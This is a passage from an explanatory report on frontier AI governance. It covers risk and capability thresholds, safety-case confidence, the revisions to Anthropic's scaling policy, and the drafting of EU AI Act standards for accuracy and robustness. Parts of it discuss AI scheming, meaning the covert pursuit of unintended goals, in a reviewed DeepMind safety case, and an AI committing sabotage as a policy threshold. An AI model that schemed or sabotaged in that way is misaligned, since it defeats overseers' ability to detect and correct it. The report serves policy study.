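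The NIST framework is voluntary, so a top rating does not oblige a developer to adopt any particular safeguard. But Barrett and colleagues wanted each piece of guidance to be measurable or at least documentable, so that an auditor could confirm that a developer had followed a process for finding and reducing risks, even if nobody could yet measure the risks themselves. Aviation regulators had accepted similar evidence under DO-178.

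Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, based its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 on capability. Once a model passed a certain capability level, the company had to apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-2 was for models with early signs of dangerous abilities, such as giving bioweapon instructions that were too unreliable to be useful. The ASL-3 rules on releasing models were mainly meant to stop people with modest resources and expertise from getting help with chemical or biological weapons. To comply, Anthropic developed classifiers, which are programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers (Anthropic, 2026). It activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. It had deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it could not yet specify the right safeguards for models several generations away.

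Computing power is the easiest trigger to check. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and puts stricter duties on its developer. In 2025 Anthony Aguirre, director of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, proposed combining this kind of trigger with capability. A model's tier would depend on how many of three properties it has to a high degree: autonomy, generality and intelligence. A model strong in two would need a safety case and independent audits before release. A model strong in all three would need a government's approval before training, and Aguirre would ban it if it exceeded a fixed limit on computing power.

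In June 2025 a group at Oxford University published *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo on the results of a meeting of experts from government, industry, academia and civil society. The memo returns to harm as the trigger but combines severity with probability, so that a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. Developers would use forecasts to place a model in a tier before training, then reassess it during training, before release and whenever the dangers changed, for instance because someone found a new way around its safeguards. They would also leave a margin for measurement error, wider in the higher tiers.

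The memo describes two ways to attach practices to a tier. One is an outcome-based requirement called a "risk budget", under which the developer may choose any safeguards that bring the estimated risk down to an acceptable level. The other is for a regulator to prescribe safeguards for everyone in the tier, whatever they cost. Caputo and colleagues think prescription might work better while little is known about how well safeguards work, or if regulators don't trust companies to weigh cost against risk. For example, they think protecting a model's weights from theft may be worth requiring regardless of cost.

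### Using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes risk thresholds from capability thresholds. A risk threshold is a limit on how likely a given harm may be, while a capability threshold is the level of ability at which a model's developer has to add safeguards. The paper recommends that companies choose risk thresholds first and use them to help set capability thresholds. This requires a risk model, which traces the steps from an AI model's abilities to the eventual harm.

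Suppose, for example, that a model must not raise the yearly chance of a biological attack with at least 1,000 deaths by more than one in 10,000. Analysts estimate that 100 groups a year would attempt such an attack, and that each would succeed one time in a million without AI. A model that doubled every group's chance would add

100 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/10,000 per year,

which is exactly the limit. The capability threshold is therefore the ability to double a group's chance of success. If safeguards kept 90% of the groups from getting any help, only ten would benefit, and the model could multiply their chances by 11 before it reached the same limit.

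The result depends heavily on the estimates. If 1,000 groups were trying instead of 100, the doubling would add ten times the permitted risk. A company can test what its model does but can't easily count hostile groups. Caputo and colleagues suggest that governments are better placed to supply such information.

Koessler and colleagues argue that risk thresholds require people to decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, which leaves less room for motivated reasoning when a product is ready. Risk thresholds also help companies compare different dangers and spend their safety budgets consistently. But estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable, and a firm threshold would tempt companies to produce low estimates. For now, the researchers want companies to base release decisions primarily on capability thresholds and to treat risk estimates as one consideration among several. They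 would use computing power only as a first filter to find models that need a closer look.

Capability is a poor proxy for consequences. A model that helps a chemist may do little for someone without a laboratory, and the same ability is more dangerous if attackers can easily remove the safeguards. Tests also give only a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find ways to get more out of it. The best argument for capability thresholds is that capability can be tested before release, whereas the harm may never occur or may occur only once.

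However, Anthropic's experience suggests that even capability is hard to judge near a threshold. Once its models passed most of the quick biology tests, the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution.

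### A limit for a million deaths

Aviation and nuclear regulators have published the probabilities they accept. Frontier AI has no agreed figures, but the frequency-consequence lines of the nuclear and chemical industries show what choosing them would involve. Suppose that a society tolerates AI causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths at a rate of one in 10,000 per year. An event with a million deaths is 1,000 times as severe. With a slope of −1, the tolerated rate is

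1/10,000 ÷ 1,000 = 1 in 10 million per year,

and with a slope of −2 it is

1/10,000 ÷ 1,000² = 1 in 10 billion per year.

These limits apply to all AI together. If ten developers get equal shares, each has a tenth.

| Slope of the line | Limit for all developers, per year | Limit for each of ten developers, per year |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 million |
| −1.5, as Farmer proposed for reactors | 1 in 316 million | 1 in 3.2 billion |
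| −2 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100 billion |

The choice of slope changes the answer by a factor of 1,000, and the starting point can change it by more. The Dutch line for a single hazardous site permits an accident with 1,000 deaths only once in a billion years, which is 100,000 times stricter than the figure assumed here.

Dividing the limit works only if every developer keeps to its share. Suppose the slope is −1 and one developer runs a risk of one in a million per year. Even if the other nine reduced their risk to zero, the total would be ten times the limit. A new company entering the market would also shrink everyone else's share, unless the regulator let the total rise.

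Researchers largely agree that companies should not choose these numbers. Koessler and colleagues call regulators the most legitimate choice. Caputo and colleagues want governments to decide after public deliberation, and say that without regulation the question is being left to companies. A company that publishes no number still accepts some level of risk each time it releases a model.

Choosing a limit is also easier than showing that a developer meets it. To demonstrate a rate no higher than one in 100 million per year from experience alone, with 95% confidence, a developer would need about 300 million years without such an event. It therefore has to rely on risk models and expert judgement. Caputo and colleagues consider cybersecurity the most promising area for numerical estimates. Companies already report many attacks, and AI will probably enable minor attacks on weak systems before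 it enables major ones, so analysts could check their forecasts against events. There is much less evidence of this kind for loss of control over an AI system.

### How much rigour a safety case needs

ISO 26262 specifies how much work carmakers must do at each level. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, point out that no standard does this for frontier AI, so developers must decide for themselves how much is enough. Their principle is that safety cases for more critical systems should provide more confidence.

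High confidence is difficult to reach because doubts accumulate. The paper examines a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks, with seven components that must all hold. For 95% confidence in the whole, each component needs about 99.3%, since

0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95.

To be 99.9% confident in the whole, experts would need to be about 99.986% confident in each part. According to the paper, experts probably can't be that sure about future events, although several independent arguments for the same claim might help.

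At the severities in the table above, any remaining doubt about the argument can outweigh the risk that the argument is meant to establish. Suppose a developer argues that its yearly risk of causing a million deaths is one in 100 million, and there is a 5% chance that the argument is wrong. If the true risk in that case would be one in 1,000, the overall risk is at least

0.05 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 20,000 per year,

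or 5,000 times the developer's share of the limit. The developer would do more good by looking for errors in the argument than by refining the estimate of one in 100 million.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, propose that the industry develop equivalents of the safety integrity levels in IEC 61508. They suggest Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels as a possible starting point. However, the companies' levels are based on capability and have no permitted failure rate, whereas a safety integrity level is based on a risk assessment and has one. Copying the structure of IEC 61508 would also copy its unproven link between techniques and failure rates. Common standards would still help assessors compare companies, since each company now defines its own levels.

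One review shows what happens when a developer doesn't classify its system. Google DeepMind had published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. It did not say how critical the system was or how rigorous the evidence should therefore be. The six reviewers behind *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) made their own assessment, using the three factors that carmakers use:

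- **Severity.** DeepMind had left "severe harm" undefined and said that society should decide what it means. The reviewers set the bar at more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. They put the possible outcomes, such as attacks on critical infrastructure, in the highest class.
- **Exposure.** The safety case covered "internal deployment", which could mean DeepMind alone or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products that billions of people use. The reviewers considered exposure substantial in either case.
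- **Controllability.** A scheming model would by definition be hard to detect, and people who supervise AI can become too trusting or tired of alerts. The reviewers concluded that nobody could assume the harm would be easy to control.

They judged the system highly critical. They wrote that a similar profile in cars or aircraft would trigger the strictest requirements, including numerical risk targets and independent assessment. The safety case did not meet that standard, though they added that the field as a whole did not either.

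The assessment was qualitative, and a system's level can depend on how an assessor interprets vague terms. If another assessor took "internal deployment" to mean use by a small research team and lowered the exposure rating by two steps, a system rated ASIL D in the car industry's scheme would drop to ASIL B. A developer therefore has to define where and how it will use a model before assessors can be expected to agree on its level.

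The existing scales also end far below the harms that most concern AI researchers. One or two deaths are enough for the top class in cars and aircraft, so an event with a million deaths would get the same grade. A developer who tries to extend the scale upwards has no obvious place to stop. Feakins and colleagues observe that the severity of an existential catastrophe would appear to be infinite, so a model with even a negligible chance of causing one would appear to pose an infinite risk.

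They answer with the British principle of reasonable practicability, which weighs the cost of a precaution against the risk. But that comparison requires a finite value for the harm. If the loss counted as infinite, no effective precaution would be disproportionate, and the company could never justify stopping adding more. A frequency-consequence line does give a finite limit on the probability. The line in the example above, extended to eight billion deaths with a slope of −1, permits about one chance in 80 billion per year. Nobody could verify such a figure, so in practice a standard would have to name the precautions required at the top severity level.

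### Companies as their own graders

A company that sets its own levels also decides when a model has reached one. Caputo and colleagues warn that competition may push companies to cut corners, especially on their most capable models, which also pose the most risk. Defenders of this approach usually reply that companies know their technology best and that a published policy pressures them to act. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to develop stronger safeguards, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

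The policy's history also shows how a company can loosen its own requirements. The 2023 version had some precise testing rules that an assessor could have checked, such as using 1% of computing power to draw out a model's abilities and leaving a sixfold safety margin below the next threshold. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced these rules with general requirements, such as matching the effort that attackers might make, because specific methods could become outdated. It also made the ASL-3 safeguards focus more on outcomes, so that it could adapt them as its understanding improved. In May 2025, the month it activated those safeguards, it stopped requiring them to protect model weights against sophisticated insiders. It said that theft by the few employees capable of it did not significantly affect the risks in question.

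Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists these changes in an appendix. Each may have been reasonable. Publishing them lets outsiders object, but no outsider had to approve them.

### The end of Anthropic's unilateral pause commitment

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed its commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. That commitment had implied that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards fell short. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own.

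Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic gave three further reasons. It often could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold, which weakened its case for action by others. The political climate had turned against regulation. Some of the safeguards at higher levels might be impossible for one company to implement alone. For example, the research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

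The example with ten developers supports part of this argument, because nine careful companies cannot keep the total risk within the limit if the tenth ignores it. But each company's risk still adds to the total, so a pause would make the world less safe only if losing the careful company's research and influence outweighed the risk its own models would have added. Anthropic considers that likely, but the claim is hard to test, and the company has a commercial interest in believing it.

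In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI say they first reacted negatively to the change but became more positive after studying it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. A footnote in the earlier policy also allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. And because a higher level could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause, the old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached it. Williams and Freund prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise that the company would not keep, and they note that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguards already in place.

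They also report that some people lost trust in Anthropic because the old commitment had seemed binding. Other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They think Anthropic could have made more promises that did not depend on competitors, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability level.

### Company frameworks in late 2026

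By March 2026, 11 other companies had frameworks similar to Anthropic's, and legislators in California, New York and the EU had drawn on them. Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels cover misuse, AI research and misalignment. The current version of Anthropic's framework, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026 and has four thresholds.

| What the AI can do | What Anthropic plans to do | What it recommends for all developers |
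|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new types of weapon | Apply protections of at least that strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on early detection | A similar argument that also covers well-funded groups |
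| Plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Publish its assessment of the models' abilities, behaviour, monitoring and risk | A strong argument that the AI will not do this |
| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams | Carry out security research, log all critical AI development and obtain outside review of its risk reports | A strong argument that covers state-backed users, malicious employees and the AI itself |

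The levels no longer come with fixed lists of future safeguards, which Anthropic found "overly rigid". A developer has to make a strong argument instead, so the recommendations effectively require a safety case. Anthropic accepts that two organisations may have very different views of what makes a good argument and would like third parties to judge, but until they do, the recommendations are not testable requirements.

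The fourth threshold shows how hard it is to write a precise trigger. It is met, for example, if AI progress runs at twice its earlier rate and automated research plausibly caused much of the increase. Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July, and acknowledges that it has "proven difficult to operationalize". Once a model crosses this threshold, the company must obtain an outside review of any risk report that it has significantly redacted. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold and whether the redactions are significant, although since April its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, has been able to request a review in other cases. An outside party also checks about once a year whether the company has followed its main procedures, but does not check the results.

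Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment until its safeguards are adequate in two cases: if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, or strong evidence that all its rivals with such models have contained the risk of catastrophe. It can also pause in other circumstances. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that on 30 November 2026 the company's chief executive announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also said that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. An outside assessor could not have told from the July policy alone whether Anthropic had to do either, because the conditions depend on what the company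 knows about its rivals.

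## Europe's attempt to write testable requirements for high-risk AI, 2023 to 2026

A company that writes its own safety policy can rewrite it. The European Union has tried to prevent this for part of the AI industry by putting the duties in a law, the AI Act of 2024, and the technical details in harmonised standards. The standards have taken much longer than the law, and by late October 2026 only one of those the European Commission had requested carried legal weight.

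### General duties in the law, details in the standards

Since 1985, EU product laws have stated only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to standards bodies. The AI Act follows the same pattern. It requires high-risk AI systems to have, among other things, a risk management system, suitable data, logs, effective human oversight and an "appropriate level of accuracy". In May 2023, before the Act was final, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards explaining how to meet these requirements. The request covers ten topics, and their joint committee, JTC 21, does most of the drafting.

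A provider, the Act's term for a company that develops a system and puts it on the market, may show compliance without following the standards. But following a standard cited in the Official Journal gives the system a presumption of conformity. The European Commission explains that this shifts the burden of proof, so an authority that doubts the system has to show that it breaks the law.

The wording of the standards matters more because most providers are allowed to assess their own systems, as *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) points out. If a standard said only that accuracy must be "suitable for the intended purpose", the provider would judge its own system first and would probably find it suitable. An authority that disagreed would then have to disprove that judgement, and the standard would give it no criterion to use.

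### One class for very different harms

The Act bans a few practices, puts strict duties on high-risk systems, requires transparency about some others and leaves the rest largely unregulated. A system can be high-risk for two reasons. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including employment, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Annex I covers products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. AI is high-risk under Annex I if it is such a product or a safety component of one, and if that law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale.

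The AI Act does not divide high-risk systems into assurance levels. A program that ranks job applicants has to meet the same articles as one that performs a safety function in a power grid. In aviation, DO-178C requires stricter work as the possible failure gets worse. The AI Act allows some adjustment, because an "appropriate" level of accuracy can rise with the possible harm, but the provider initially decides how far it should rise. Severity therefore helps determine whether a system has to meet the requirements, but the Act does not specify how much stricter the work should be for the most dangerous systems.

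A single class is easier to apply than severity ratings. Assessors will usually agree that a program for screening job applications is a recruitment system, but a company can badly misjudge severity, as Boeing did with MCAS. Many of the harms, such as wrongly losing a job offer or a place at university, are also hard to rank against each other. However, one set of standards has to suit both the mildest and the most dangerous systems in the class, which encourages general wording.

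### What the Joint Research Centre asked for

*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, describes the standards the JRC hoped to see. The views in it are its authors' and not necessarily the Commission's. It begins by explaining that existing ISO and IEC standards on AI mostly help an organisation protect its own objectives, while the Act is meant to protect the health, safety and rights of individuals. For example, a bank might treat an unfair lending model mainly as a threat to its reputation, but the Act requires it to consider the people whom the model refuses.

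JRC also wants standards to cover the product as well as the organisation, and the product's whole life, from the first idea to monitoring in use. They should be "sufficiently prescriptive and clear". A document that contains only guidance and recommendations cannot support a presumption of conformity, because it sets no requirements. But JRC warns that a large number of requirements would be counterproductive, especially if they are abstract. It wants precise descriptions of the processes, techniques and methods that make a system trustworthy, so that someone can verify them.

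JRC wants most of these requirements to apply to every kind of high-risk system, which makes them difficult to specify in detail. For each topic, it concedes that standards may be unable to set the details for every system, and suggests what they could specify instead.

| Topic | Hard to fix for every system | What the standard should fix |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | The measures that reduce each risk | The process, the outcomes to achieve and the criteria for testing the measures |
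| Record-keeping | A full list of events to log | A minimum set, such as times, versions and user actions, and rules for planning and testing the logs |
| Human oversight | The oversight measures | How to choose them and how to test that they work, with real people where necessary |
| Accuracy | Metrics and thresholds | How to show that the chosen metrics and thresholds are appropriate, and how to measure accuracy reliably |
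| Robustness | Techniques and ways of measuring | Criteria for choosing techniques, and the conditions for tests |
| Cybersecurity | Specific protections | Security objectives, and how tests should verify them |

The compromise is to prescribe how a provider chooses, justifies and tests a threshold, but leave the threshold itself to the provider. This management-based requirement produces an outcome-based one, because once the provider commits to a figure, an assessor can test the system against it. British inspectors can similarly hold an oil company to the procedures in its own safety case. But the assessor still needs a way to decide whether the provider's figure is strict enough.

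Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lost in Vagueness* that it is "hardly feasible" to write standards that are both generic and sensitive to context, as JRC asks. They prefer the Commission's original request, which calls for verifiable specifications and, where relevant, separate ones for particular uses. Under that request, a standard that cannot cover every use should at least offer a range of technical options and explain how to apply them. JRC does not rule out separate standards for particular sectors or technologies, so the disagreement is mainly about how much to rely on them.

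### The drafts and the missed deadlines

Three of the standards show how far the work has come. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

| Standard | Subject | Main questions for the provider | Status in late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Has it found the foreseeable risks to people, and do its safeguards work? | In development |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | How did it choose, measure and validate its metrics? | In development |
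| EN 18286, formerly prEN 18286 | Quality management | Can its organisation keep its systems compliant, including after sale? | Published and cited in the Official Journal |

For risk management, the JRC expects documented evidence that the provider has identified and addressed all relevant foreseeable risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Tests with suitable metrics and thresholds should show that each safeguard works. For example, a recruitment company that relies on staff to catch unfair rejections should have to measure how many they catch. An assessor can check such a result but will find it harder to establish that the list of risks is complete, as the Nimrod safety case showed.

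According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, the accuracy and robustness standard is meant to explain how to select, measure and validate accuracy metrics and what to document. CEN and CENELEC still listed it as "under drafting" in January 2026. The researchers expect it to focus on procedure and leave the hardest choices to providers, and ultimately to the authorities that enforce the Act.

The quality management standard was the first to succeed. The Commission announced its citation on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. The Commission had considered using the existing international standard ISO/IEC 42001 but rejected it because its purpose and concept of risk differed from the Act's. It is not surprising that the management standard came first, since a duty to plan, record and review can be worded in much the same way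 for a hospital and a recruitment agency. But a provider that follows the standard gains a presumption of conformity only for the matters it covers, and could be well run and still sell an inaccurate system.

The European Commission described how it judges the drafts in its February 2026 reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Its checklist, agreed with CEN and CENELEC, is close to the two-assessor test. The text must leave no room for arbitrary choices, and tests must be reproducible and show compliance in an objectively verifiable way. Requirements should concern the product's design and properties rather than the company's competence or resources. This last criterion suits a standard on accuracy much better than one on quality management, which is necessarily about the company.

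About a dozen officials applied the checklist to all the drafts in February 2025. They found that the level of detail in the technical requirements was one of the main problems, and they also criticised the drafts' scope and how they fitted together. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research briefing updated in October 2026, records that CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025. JRC had already noted in 2024 that experts were struggling to agree even on which standards to write.

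The EU postponed the high-risk rules partly because the standards were missing. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), dated 8 July 2026, amended the Act and took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have applied. The National Law Review reports that the date for the uses in Annex III moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, it moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. For machinery, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* instead requires the Commission to write the high-risk requirements into the EU's machinery rules, and lets manufacturers use the AI Act's standards in the meantime.

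The delay means job applicants have to wait another 16 months for the protections the Act promised them. Essential requirements in EU product law are supposed to be precise enough for companies and authorities to assess compliance even without a standard. The decision to wait suggests that legislators doubted this would work for AI.

### A testable clause for a recruitment system

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy". The Commission's request to the standards bodies defines accuracy broadly, as a system's ability to perform the task it was designed for. Before an assessor can check this, a standard has to settle four questions that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify: which metrics to use, how to balance them, how to measure them and where to set the threshold.

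A hypothetical program reads job applications and decides which ones a human recruiter will see. The assessor has 20,000 past applications, 1,000 of them from qualified people.

**Metrics.** The simplest metric, the share of decisions that are correct, can be misleading when few applicants are qualified. A program that rejected everyone would correctly reject 19,000 of the 20,000 applications and score 95%. The researchers give a similar example, a skin cancer app advertised as 99.8% accurate. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program that never detected it could score about as well. Recall and precision are more informative here. Recall is the share of qualified applicants whom the program forwards, and precision is the share of forwarded applicants who are qualified.

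**Balance.** A developer can combine the two into a single figure, the F1 score, which is

2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

A program with 90% recall and 50% precision has a combined score (F1) of 0.64, as does one with 50% recall and 90% precision. Of the 1,000 qualified applicants, the first program wrongly rejects 100 and the second rejects 500. Both would pass or both would fail under a standard that limited only the combined score, so the clause needs separate limits for recall and precision.

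The test applications must resemble those the program will receive, and the developer must not have used them for training. Somebody must also decide which applicants were qualified. The clause could require three recruiters to judge each application independently, with the majority view deciding.

Suppose the standard's drafters want at least 90% recall. Because a test covers only a sample of cases, they set the pass mark slightly higher, at 920 out of 1,000. A program with a true recall of exactly 90% would have only about a 2% chance of passing.

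The resulting clause might read: "The assessor shall test the system on 20,000 applications that the assessor keeps secret, including 1,000 from applicants whom at least two of three recruiters judged qualified. The system shall forward at least 920 of these qualified applicants, and at least half of all the applicants it forwards shall be qualified." Two assessors with the same applications and the same version of the system would reach the same verdict by counting.

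The clause also shows why the choice of metric matters. A program that only just met it would pass on 920 qualified and 920 unqualified applicants. It would make 1,000 errors, for an accuracy of 95%, the same as the program that rejects everyone.

The Act also requires providers to document accuracy for particular groups of people, which requires a large test. If the test included only 200 qualified women over 50, a program with 90% recall for them would have about a one in five chance of reaching the 92% pass mark by luck. Testing 1,000 qualified people in each group would solve this problem, but two sexes, four age bands and five ethnic groups make 40 combinations. If one applicant in 20 is qualified, the assessor would need 800,000 applications. Developers usually make sure that a test has the right proportions of each characteristic separately. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that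 this can leave discrimination against a particular combination, such as black women, undetected.

Even a clause that produces a clear verdict contains several value judgements:

- Who counts as qualified. If the recruiters undervalue people who took a career break, a program that does the same will pass.
- How many unqualified applications a recruiter should have to read to avoid missing a qualified one. The clause accepts one for every qualified applicant passed on.
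- How many qualified people the program may reject. The drafters could compare it with human recruiters, but would have to choose between the average recruiter and the best one.
- Which groups deserve a separate test, and whether the same threshold should apply to all of them.

JRC's approach would leave most of these judgements to the provider. The clause would then read roughly: "The provider shall set separate minimum levels for recall and precision before testing, record its reasons, and show that the system meets them on representative applications not used in training." An assessor could check the dates, the data and the results. But a provider that set its minimum recall at 60% and wrote a plausible justification could comply even if its program rejected 400 of every 1,000 qualified applicants.

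A standard could narrow that gap without setting a number for every system. It could require the program to do at least as well as the screening process it replaces, on the same applications. If human screeners advanced 88% of qualified applicants, the program would have to advance at least 88% of them. This works only where an existing process can be measured, and it would allow the program to make as many errors as that process does.

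Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues go further and conclude that prescribed metrics and uniform thresholds "cannot work" for high-risk AI. They make a good case against a single threshold for the whole class, but a weaker one against standards for narrow products, since the Commission's specification for HIV tests already sets metrics and thresholds. A committee could plausibly do the same for skin cancer detection. The drawback would be a long list of standards that somebody would have to agree on and maintain.

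### Tests that do not carry over

Article 15 also requires robustness, which is even harder to specify than accuracy. Broadly, a system is robust if its performance stays stable when conditions change. Tamponi and colleagues argue that this definition means little until someone states which aspect of performance must stay stable and under which changes. Both depend on the use, the data and the type of model.

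Two research projects used the same kind of neural network to detect disease in medical images, but tested its robustness differently. In the kidney cancer project, the danger was that someone might deliberately alter an image to make the system misclassify it, so the researchers tested it with six kinds of attack. The other project looked for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. Its network was trained on images from a Chinese hospital, so the researchers tested whether it still worked on American ones. Either system could pass its own test and fail the other's, so a clause that required only a "robustness test" would let each provider choose the easier one.

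Tamponi and colleagues propose layered standards. General standards would set shared principles and terms, while more specific ones would list the relevant disturbances for each field and suggest how to test for them. The standards bodies would also keep a public collection of recommended methods, to which providers could contribute. This would give an assessor much more guidance than a general clause. However, providers have an interest in recommending tests that their own systems pass, so someone independent would need to review their proposals.

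Another objection is to comparing AI with physical products. A crash test uses only a few speeds and angles, but engineers understand the forces well enough to draw conclusions about similar crashes. A benchmark, a fixed set of test questions or cases for AI, provides no such basis for conclusions about similar cases. A recruitment program that does well on applications from accountants may do badly on those from nurses, or on the same accountants' applications in a different layout. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about ordinary software. A further danger with AI is that the model may have seen the test questions during training.

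Testing is still useful despite this objection. The recruitment clause avoids the worst of the problem because its test applications are secret and come from the setting where the company will use the program. The result is a statistical estimate for similar applications, valid only while the applicants and the program stay much the same. A general benchmark score for the underlying model would not justify the same conclusion. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks, but Tamponi and colleagues point out that the Act does not specify what makes a benchmark suitable or who should maintain it.

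AI agents, which carry out a series of actions with little supervision, fit this scheme poorly. Suppose a company replaces the screening program with an agent that reads applications, searches the web for information about candidates, writes to them and arranges interviews. If the agent handles each step correctly 98% of the time and a typical case takes 20 steps, with independent errors, the chance that it makes no mistake is

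0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67.

Testing single steps would therefore be misleading. The assessor would have to test whole cases, but the agent may take a different route each time, and the websites it consults change. Errors also differ greatly in severity, from a nuisance such as a badly worded email to a search that confuses a candidate with a convicted fraudster, which could end the candidate's chances of being hired. A test based on the screening program's clause would still measure whether qualified applicants get through, but not what the agent does along the way.

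The Act also bases its requirements on a system's intended purpose, which is easier to state for a program built to screen job applicants than for a general assistant that a recruiter uses for screening. The JRC says the standards should apply to high-risk systems that contain general-purpose models. The Commission's request for standards does not cover the duties of those models' developers, for which the EU has relied on a voluntary Code of Practice.

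### Who makes the value judgements

Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, criticise the EU for leaving questions about fundamental rights to technical committees. In the recruitment clause, for example, statisticians can work out how many applications the test needs, but they can't determine from their expertise how many qualified people a company may wrongly reject. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues observe that European standards committees typically avoid such questions. If they do so here, the decision falls to the provider, which has a financial interest in a lenient threshold.

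Outsiders also have difficulty finding out who sits on the committee. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the work. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, and to make consultants name their clients. The Commission responded by citing a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. But it also said that it holds no official statistics and that the membership list omits professional affiliations. Outsiders cannot tell which account is more accurate without knowing whom the independents work for.

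The Commission considers it reasonable for industry to have a central role because the work requires technical expertise and companies are the main users of the standards. It points out that groups representing consumers, trade unions and small businesses take part with EU funding. The small business group leads the working group responsible for the risk management and quality management standards.

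The two sides also disagree about the law. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public interest in access to them can override commercial interests. The Commission argues that the ruling applies only once the Official Journal has cited a standard, and that releasing drafts and minutes would harm CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards through their members. Anyone may comment on a draft during its public consultation, but by then the committee has made many of its choices, and readers see the proposed text without the arguments behind it.

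On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). If the committee published its minutes, people could at least see who had argued for a particular threshold or against having one.

The EU could also take such decisions away from the committee. The Act allows the Commission to issue its own "common specifications", as the Commission did for medical tests. The Commission has a better claim than a private committee to decide how many errors are acceptable, because an elected parliament supervises it. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to use this power, but said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

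## Rules, principles and audits for frontier developers, 2024 to 2026

Separate laws, codes and voluntary commitments apply to companies that develop general-purpose models. Most let each developer write its own safety framework and then expect the developer to follow it. Researchers disagree about whether governments should eventually replace these frameworks with detailed rules. Auditors are only beginning to work out how to check the frameworks.

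### The case for starting with principles

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, propose a way to decide how specific a safety requirement should be. They place principles and rules at opposite ends of a scale. "Frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" is near one end, and an instruction to test models with a particular protocol is near the other. Each requirement can have its own place on the scale, and four questions determine how specific it should be at most:

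- How well do experts understand the risk? A detailed rule about a poorly understood danger may miss it, or burden companies for no benefit.
- Is it clear what behaviour would reduce the risk?
- How important is legal certainty? Companies and inspectors can usually check compliance with a rule more easily.
- Do the companies' interests match the public's? If they don't, the regulator needs either more specific rules or closer supervision.

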